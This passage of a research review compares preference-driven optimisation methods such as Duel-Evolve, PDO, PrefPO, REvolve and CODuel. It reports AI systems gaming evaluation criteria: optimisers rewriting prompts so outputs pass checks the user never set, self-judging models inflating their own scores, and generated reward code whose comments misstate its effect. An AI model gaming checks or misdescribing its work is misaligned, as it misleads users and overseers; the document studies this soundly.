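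Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge these essays, and its scores went wrong only inside the loop. Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores drifted from the human ones, more with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared context leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way.

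GPT-4's scores were also too high, but human scores for its later essays rose as well. Both models are now very old, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today. A later hint comes from Li and colleagues' TPO method, where correcting for answer length removed most of one model's gain in win rate.

Unlike in Feedback Descent, the judge in the essay loop scored candidates instead of comparing them, and every revision replaced the previous version whether or not it was better. In the drawing experiment, GPT-5 mini both draws and judges, but the judge receives two pictures while the drawing model receives code and earlier comments. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this separation should reduce the risk, although it can't remove a bias that the model applies to every picture. An easy check would be to have a different model or a few people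 compare the first and last drawings.

A scoring program can make mistakes too. For three of the six proteins, the best molecules from Feedback Descent scored higher than anything in the DOCKSTRING database. Lee and colleagues treat this as a discovery of new drug-like molecules, but the score is a computer's prediction of binding. The search might have found molecules that bind well or molecules that the program overrates, and only a laboratory test could show which.

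ICPL has a similar weakness. If a volunteer judges speed by how soon a humanoid leaves the picture, a humanoid that runs towards the nearest edge will look faster than it is. Repeated selection could favour such a humanoid even though the model isn't told how the volunteer decides. Nothing in the trials suggests that this happened on purpose.

### What a person can check in the reward code

ICPL's reward functions are short programs, so someone who can read Python can see which behaviours they reward and with what weights. This is not possible with a reward model fitted to comparisons, because what it rewards is encoded across thousands of parameters or more. Reading the code would quickly have exposed the sign error in the Humanoid trial, which the volunteer could not see in a video.

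The comments in the code are less trustworthy than the code. The appendix to *ICPL* prints the winning reward functions from the jumping trial, which include a term with the comment "encourages proper leg extension and contraction". In round 1, its formula is exp(−|m|/0.1), where *m* is the average angle of six knee and ankle joints. This is largest when *m* is zero, so the term rewards legs in their neutral position. In round 5, the model changed the formula to average the absolute values of the angles, so any bend in any of the six joints lowers the reward.

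Similarly, in round 4 the model raised the temperature of the term for sideways movement from 0.05 to 0.1, with a comment that this would penalise such movement more. The change instead weakened the penalty, which for a sideways shift of 0.05 fell from 63% to 39% of the term's maximum value.

But the code alone would also have misled a reader about the result. The reward function discouraged bent legs, and the humanoid learned to bend both of them. One likely reason is that the reward for moving upwards has no upper limit, while the leg term can never exceed 1, so the humanoid earns more reward by bending its legs if that produces a higher jump. Working this out requires some idea of how fast the humanoid can move, which isn't in the code.

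The term for contact forces on the legs is even harder to assess. Its temperature went from 10 to 1, then to 5, 0.1 and 0.5 over the first five rounds. Whether the term still had any effect at 0.1 depends on how large the forces are. The training records would show this, because a term that no longer matters stays near zero. A reviewer would need those records as well as the code, and would still have to watch the video to see whether the humanoid jumps like a person.

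## How else can accumulated comparisons be used?

ICPL and Feedback Descent act on each verdict once and make little further use of it, so a single mistake can misdirect the search. A program can instead keep every verdict and use them all to estimate how good each candidate is, so that later verdicts can outweigh a mistake.

### Pooling verdicts into strengths

Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, use one language model both to write candidates and to compare them. The program keeps a pool of up to 200 candidates and repeats three steps:

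1. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts so far, which gives each candidate an estimated strength and a margin of uncertainty.
2. It chooses pairs to compare, and the language model judges each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, the program ignores the pair.
3. It puts several promising candidates, called parents, into the prompt, and the language model writes a batch of new ones.

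The fit estimates a single number, the strength, for each candidate and uses no neural network. These strengths apply only to candidates already in the pool, whereas a reward model can also score candidates that have never been compared. Duel-Evolve relies on the language model to generalise. The model is given the parents and their strengths and must infer what would do better.

Suppose candidate A has beaten B in eight of ten comparisons, A and C have each won once against the other, and B and C have never met. The fit needs a starting assumption, here that strengths follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. It then gives these estimates:

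| Candidate | Record | Estimated strength | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8–2 against B, 1–1 against C | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| B | 2–8 against A | −0.79 | 0.71 |
| C | 1–1 against A | 0.32 | 1.16 |

C matched a strong candidate, so its estimate is high, but with only two comparisons the estimate is very uncertain. The fit also predicts that C would beat B 75 per cent of the time, although the two have never been compared.

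Duel-Evolve chooses the next pair with a version of Double Thompson Sampling. The program draws a random strength for each candidate from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation in the table, and pairs the two candidates with the highest draws. (The original rule makes a separate set of draws for each member of the pair.) If the draws are 0.6 for A, −1.1 for B and 1.4 for C, the program compares A with C. With these estimates, it chooses that pair about three times in four. B is probably not the best candidate, so an eleventh comparison with A would be mostly wasted, while C might be the best and needs more testing.

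### How much does Duel-Evolve gain?

Karlekar and colleagues tested the method on 150 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MathBench, using Google's small model Gemma 3 4B. Each generation added 12 candidates written from six parents. The accuracy of the top-rated answer rose from 57 to 90 per cent in the first ten generations and reached 94 per cent by generation 64. The best competing method, Feedback Descent, was 20 points behind according to one part of the paper and 22 according to another.

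Gemma 3 4B was by far the least consistent judge in Brocai and Becker's test, but pooling its many verdicts gave a reasonable ranking. Duel-Evolve may benefit from pooling verdicts in the same way.

On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the larger Gemma 3 27B solved 37.4 per cent after 200 generations. Karlekar and colleagues report a lead of more than 12 percentage points over Feedback Descent and GEPA, while the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Duel-Evolve* reports more than 11, a difference of about one problem. If the scores were independent, a 12-point gap would be just under two standard errors, so this result is less certain than the one on MathBench.

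The competing methods also had different resources. Duel-Evolve generated about 1,800 candidates per mathematics question and up to 8,000 per programming problem. If Feedback Descent wrote one challenger per generation, as in its basic algorithm, it generated 150 and 200, respectively. GEPA searched for one prompt for all the mathematics questions, while Duel-Evolve ran a separate search for each question. On the programming problems, GEPA was so slow that Karlekar and colleagues stopped it after 125 iterations and extended its score to the end of the plot.

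The most useful control is repeated sampling, with the same model picking the winner through the same kind of comparisons. It did much worse than Duel-Evolve on MathBench but was competitive on LiveCodeBench. However, a fair version would need about as many candidates as Duel-Evolve. With four options per question, 1,800 attempts will probably include the right answer, and the model then has to recognise it.

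The results also don't show that the preferences give the model useful information. The mathematics prompt describes the parents as drafts that may contain mistakes and instructs the model to audit them, which could help regardless of the parents' strengths. The printed programming template has no line for a parent's strength, but it includes explanations of a recent win and a recent loss, the model's own notes, and the results of running the code on a few public tests. Giving the model the same parents without the strengths or explanations would show what the verdicts add beyond their use in choosing the parents.

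Karlekar and colleagues warn that the method will amplify any bias in the model's judgments, such as a preference for confident answers.

### Separate tallies for prompts

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, apply Double Thompson Sampling to prompts. Their Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) runs two prompts on the same example, and a language model judge picks the better output. The judge decides which answer is correct if the two differ, and compares the reasoning if they agree.

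PDO doesn't calculate strengths. It keeps a separate tally for each pair of prompts and ranks the prompts by Copeland score, which is the number of rivals a prompt beats more often than not. If A, B and C from the earlier example were prompts, PDO would choose the next pair as follows:

1. It draws a plausible win rate for each prompt against each rival, based on that pair's tally. With a record of 8–2, A's win rate against B averages 75 per cent in these draws. Between B and C, every rate is equally likely.
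2. The prompt that beats the most rivals in these draws takes the first place. This is usually A, since its drawn win rate against B exceeds one half 97 per cent of the time.
3. PDO draws again and picks the opponent with the highest drawn chance of beating A. That is usually C, whose draws average 50 per cent, compared with 25 for B.

A filter also removes prompts and opponents that the tallies have practically ruled out.

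Both versions of the rule usually pair A with C, but PDO doesn't use B's and C's results against A to estimate how B compares with C. Fifty prompts form 1,225 pairs, so keeping a separate tally for each pair takes many more verdicts than estimating 50 strengths. However, separate tallies can record a cycle, while the Bradley-Terry model can only give the prompts in the cycle nearly equal strengths.

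Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to write the prompts, answer the questions and judge the answers. Averaged over ten runs, PDO was the most accurate of the methods that were given no correct answers on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The gains were often within the variation between runs, but on Web of Lies, where the model must work out who is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 86.1 to 94.2 per cent.

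SPO, one of the baselines, compares the current prompt with a revised one in each round and keeps the winner, much like Feedback Descent without the history of explanations. SPO made 60 judge calls per run (three in each of 20 rounds), while PDO made at least 750 comparisons (at least 25 in each of 30 rounds). Some of PDO's lead may therefore come from calling the judge more often.

A better test of the rule is to give random pairing the same number of comparisons. Wu and colleagues did this on four types of question from MS MARCO, a set of real web searches, and had a language model score the answers from 1 to 5.

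| Method | Round | Description | Entity | Numeric | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 5 | 4.52 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Random pairs | 5 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 3.89 | 4.20 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 15 | 4.61 | 4.48 | 4.11 | 4.45 |
| Random pairs | 15 | 4.48 | 4.44 | 4.00 | 4.33 |

The final gain is only about 0.1 points. But Double Thompson Sampling did about as well after five rounds as random pairing did after 15, so it needed roughly a third of the comparisons.

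PDO also replaces its ten worst prompts with variations on its best ones after rounds 10 and 20. Compared with keeping the original pool, this gave a statistically significant improvement on eight of the 16 reasoning tasks and no significant loss on any. In these experiments, PDO used the verdicts to choose which prompts to vary, but not to decide what to change in them. The model instead followed general tips, such as changing the tone or adding examples.

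The judge's ability limits the whole procedure, because more comparisons reduce random error but can't make up for knowledge the judge lacks. On Geometric, a task about recognising shapes from drawing code, Llama as the judge picked the correct answer 59 per cent of the time when two prompts disagreed, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The prompt PDO chose scored 59.8 per cent, while the prompt chosen from the same pool using labelled examples scored 71.2. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, the rate of correct verdicts rose to 87 per cent and PDO overtook SPO on this task.

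### Written feedback without labelled data

PDO's judge writes a reason for each verdict, but the model that writes new prompts doesn't receive it. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, pass the judge's comments on. Their method needs only a starting prompt and a description of what a good output is like:

1. The program picks two prompts at random from a pool and runs both.
2. The judge sees the outputs but not the prompts, chooses the better output, and writes what the other one got wrong.
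3. A language model rewrites the losing prompt in response.
4. The new prompt joins the pool, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

PrefPO edits the losing prompt because the comments mostly describe its faults, whereas Feedback Descent edits the winner. PrefPO's editing model also receives the conversation with the judge, including both sets of outputs, but not earlier comparisons, so only the pool of prompts accumulates.

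Singhal and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge and rewrite prompts for the older GPT-4o. The table shows average accuracy on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

| Method | Correct answers available while writing prompts? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | No | 71.3% |
| Existing prompts with three worked examples | Yes, in the examples | 82.9% |
| PrefPO without labels | No | 83.9% |
| TextGrad | Yes | 85.0% |
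| GEPA | Yes | 87.0% |
| MIPROv2 | Yes | 87.3% |
| PrefPO with labels | Yes | 87.5% |

Without labels, PrefPO does much better than the plain question but only slightly better than the existing worked examples. It nearly matches its labelled version on six tasks and scores 8 to 14 points lower on the other three. Even this version may not be fully label-free, because it appears to use a labelled validation set to choose the final prompt.

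A variant gives each prompt an Elo rating and always compares the two highest-rated prompts. On IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 instructions that GPT-4o sometimes fails to follow, it did no better than random pairing (81.1 against 82.4 per cent). This doesn't contradict PDO's results, since 15 verdicts per run provide little evidence of which prompts are best. When GPT-4o was both writer and judge, replacing the writer with GPT-5 added 11.5 points, while replacing the judge added only 6.1.

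TextGrad scored 84.5 per cent on the same test, which counts a prompt as successful only if GPT-4o follows every instruction in all 20 runs. Both methods also use this criterion to choose among their prompts, so luck strongly affects the reported scores if they come from the same 20 runs. A prompt that works 95 per cent of the time passes all 20 runs about 36 per cent of the time. Among 15 such prompts, at least one would almost certainly pass, even if the feedback improved none of them.

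### Prompts that game the criterion

Singhal and colleagues also looked for what they call prompt hacking, in which the new prompt meets the criterion by changing the task. For example, a user asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad rewrote the prompt to require exactly 65. The output passes the check, but the user never asked for that length. Other rewritten prompts lowered a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the user had allowed.

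A language model flagged 37.2 per cent of PrefPO's prompts for such changes, compared with 85.8 per cent of TextGrad's. Telling PrefPO to make only minimal edits reduced its rate to 31 per cent, but also lowered its test score from 82.4 to 75.7 per cent. The flags are not very precise, as the model also flagged 12.8 per cent of the original, unoptimised prompts. No people checked the results.

The gap between the two methods is probably real, but its cause is unclear. Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparisons lead to more cautious edits than criticism of a single prompt, and that changes build up more slowly because PrefPO doesn't keep rewriting the same prompt. Prompt length might also explain some of the gap. TextGrad's prompts grew to 14.7 times their original length and PrefPO's to 4.7 times, which leaves TextGrad more room to add restrictions.

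### Ratings for reward functions

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem as ICPL by combining ratings with written feedback. GPT-4 writes reward functions for a simulated car, a humanoid or a robot hand, and a program trains a policy on each function. In the driving task, people compare pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds, and an Elo formula turns their choices into ratings. They also tick boxes to show which aspects of the driving were good and which need work.

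REvolve is more likely to choose higher-rated reward functions as parents. GPT-4 then changes one component of a parent or combines the best components of two, using a prompt that includes the comments on those parents. A new reward function stays in the database if its rating is at least its group's average. REvolve keeps several groups separate and only occasionally moves a reward function between them, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

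If one humanoid runs fast and another stays upright, ICPL's judge must choose between them, while REvolve can keep both and merge their code later. Eureka, like ICPL, edits only its best candidate. Hazra and colleagues report that REvolve's agents outperform Eureka's when both methods use the same number of candidates per generation. REvolve differs from Eureka in its use of groups, merged code and human comments, so the better results don't by themselves show that the preferences were responsible.

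### Fitting the behaviour of a robot dog

In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2024) give the language model a smaller role. The goal is to make a robot dog look happy, sad, afraid or angry as it moves. The language model translates a description of the emotion into a speed, a body pitch and a pattern of foot contacts, which define the first candidate reward functions. Preference learning then refines these functions using people's choices.

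In ICPL, the language model has to interpret each ranking and write the next reward function, and it can add a term that nobody had thought of. Here, the numbers to adjust are known in advance, so a statistical method can do the refining. It learns more from each comparison, but it can't find a behaviour that those numbers don't describe. If a dog needed to lower its tail to look sad, no setting of speed, pitch and foot contacts would make it do so.

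Clark and colleagues report good results after as few as four queries. The language model's first guesses must account for much of this, because even four complete rankings of four gaits each would carry only about 18 bits of information. In a user study, people preferred the method's behaviours to those of the baselines 76.67 per cent of the time, with a margin of 10.59 points.

They also tried written feedback in place of preferences, but one round of it improved the behaviour only 40 per cent of the time. In one example, they blame an inaccurate gait on low-quality comments from people without expertise. Explanations therefore seem most useful from a judge who understands what can be changed, and it may be safer to ask everyone else for preferences.

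### Learning one student's taste

The methods so far look for a candidate that is good in general or good for one judge. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) consider a tutoring service whose students prefer different styles of answer. The tutor has six fixed styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples and a short cheat-sheet. Each student asks 24 questions and then leaves. For every question, the tutor shows answers in two of the styles, and the student picks one.

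Twenty-four choices are few to learn from, so the method, CODuel, also uses the choices of earlier students. Suppose most students who preferred worked examples to proofs also preferred step-by-step coaching to the cheat-sheet. When a new student picks worked examples over a proof, CODuel can raise its estimate for coaching before showing the student any coaching. It represents each student's taste with seven numbers, one for each of the six styles and one for how closely the student's choices follow another model's rating of which style suits the question. The earlier sessions provide a starting distribution for these numbers, and the new student's choices update it.

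Puech and colleagues measure success by regret, which is the total amount by which the two displayed answers fall short of the best one. If the best answer is worth 1.0 to the student and the program shows answers worth 0.7 and 0.4, the regret is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Some regret is unavoidable because the program must show two different styles. If the second-best answer is worth 0.9, the minimum regret is 0.1, so the excess regret is 0.8.

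CODuel removed 44 to 48 per cent of the excess regret of random pairs on topics and students not used to develop the method. That is 54 to 57 per cent of the reduction achieved by a similar rule that has each student's best settings from the start. These figures include the first students, for whom CODuel had no earlier sessions to draw on.

A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 simulated all the students, each from a written profile. For two of the three tests, the researchers composed 350 profiles from a list of traits. Two of the researchers also judged 204 comparisons on the students' behalf. The model's choices matched theirs 74.0 and 73.0 per cent of the time, and their choices matched each other's 69.6 per cent of the time. This shows that the model applies a profile about as well as the researchers do, but real students may be less consistent than a profile, and their tastes may share less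 structure than those in profiles built from a common list of traits.

### In the context or outside it

The table shows where each method keeps the preferences and what the language model receives when it writes something new.

| Method | Separate statistical model | What the language model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Duel-Evolve | A Bradley-Terry strength for each candidate | Parents with their strengths, or with explanations of a win and a loss |
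| Prompt Duel Optimizer | A tally for each pair of prompts | A leading prompt and general tips |
| PrefPO | None in the main version | The losing prompt, both sets of outputs, and the judge's verdict and comments |
| REvolve | An Elo rating for each reward function | One or two parents with people's comments |
| Language-guided preference learning | A preference learner that refines the reward | A description of the behaviour, for the first candidates |
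| CODuel | Seven numbers for each student and a distribution over students | The question and a fixed style |

Of these systems, only PrefPO relies entirely on the context, as ICPL and Feedback Descent do. Duel-Evolve and REvolve choose parents with a statistical model and guide the next attempt with text in the prompt. The Prompt Duel Optimizer, language-guided preference learning and CODuel keep the preferences outside the context, so their language models never have to interpret a verdict.
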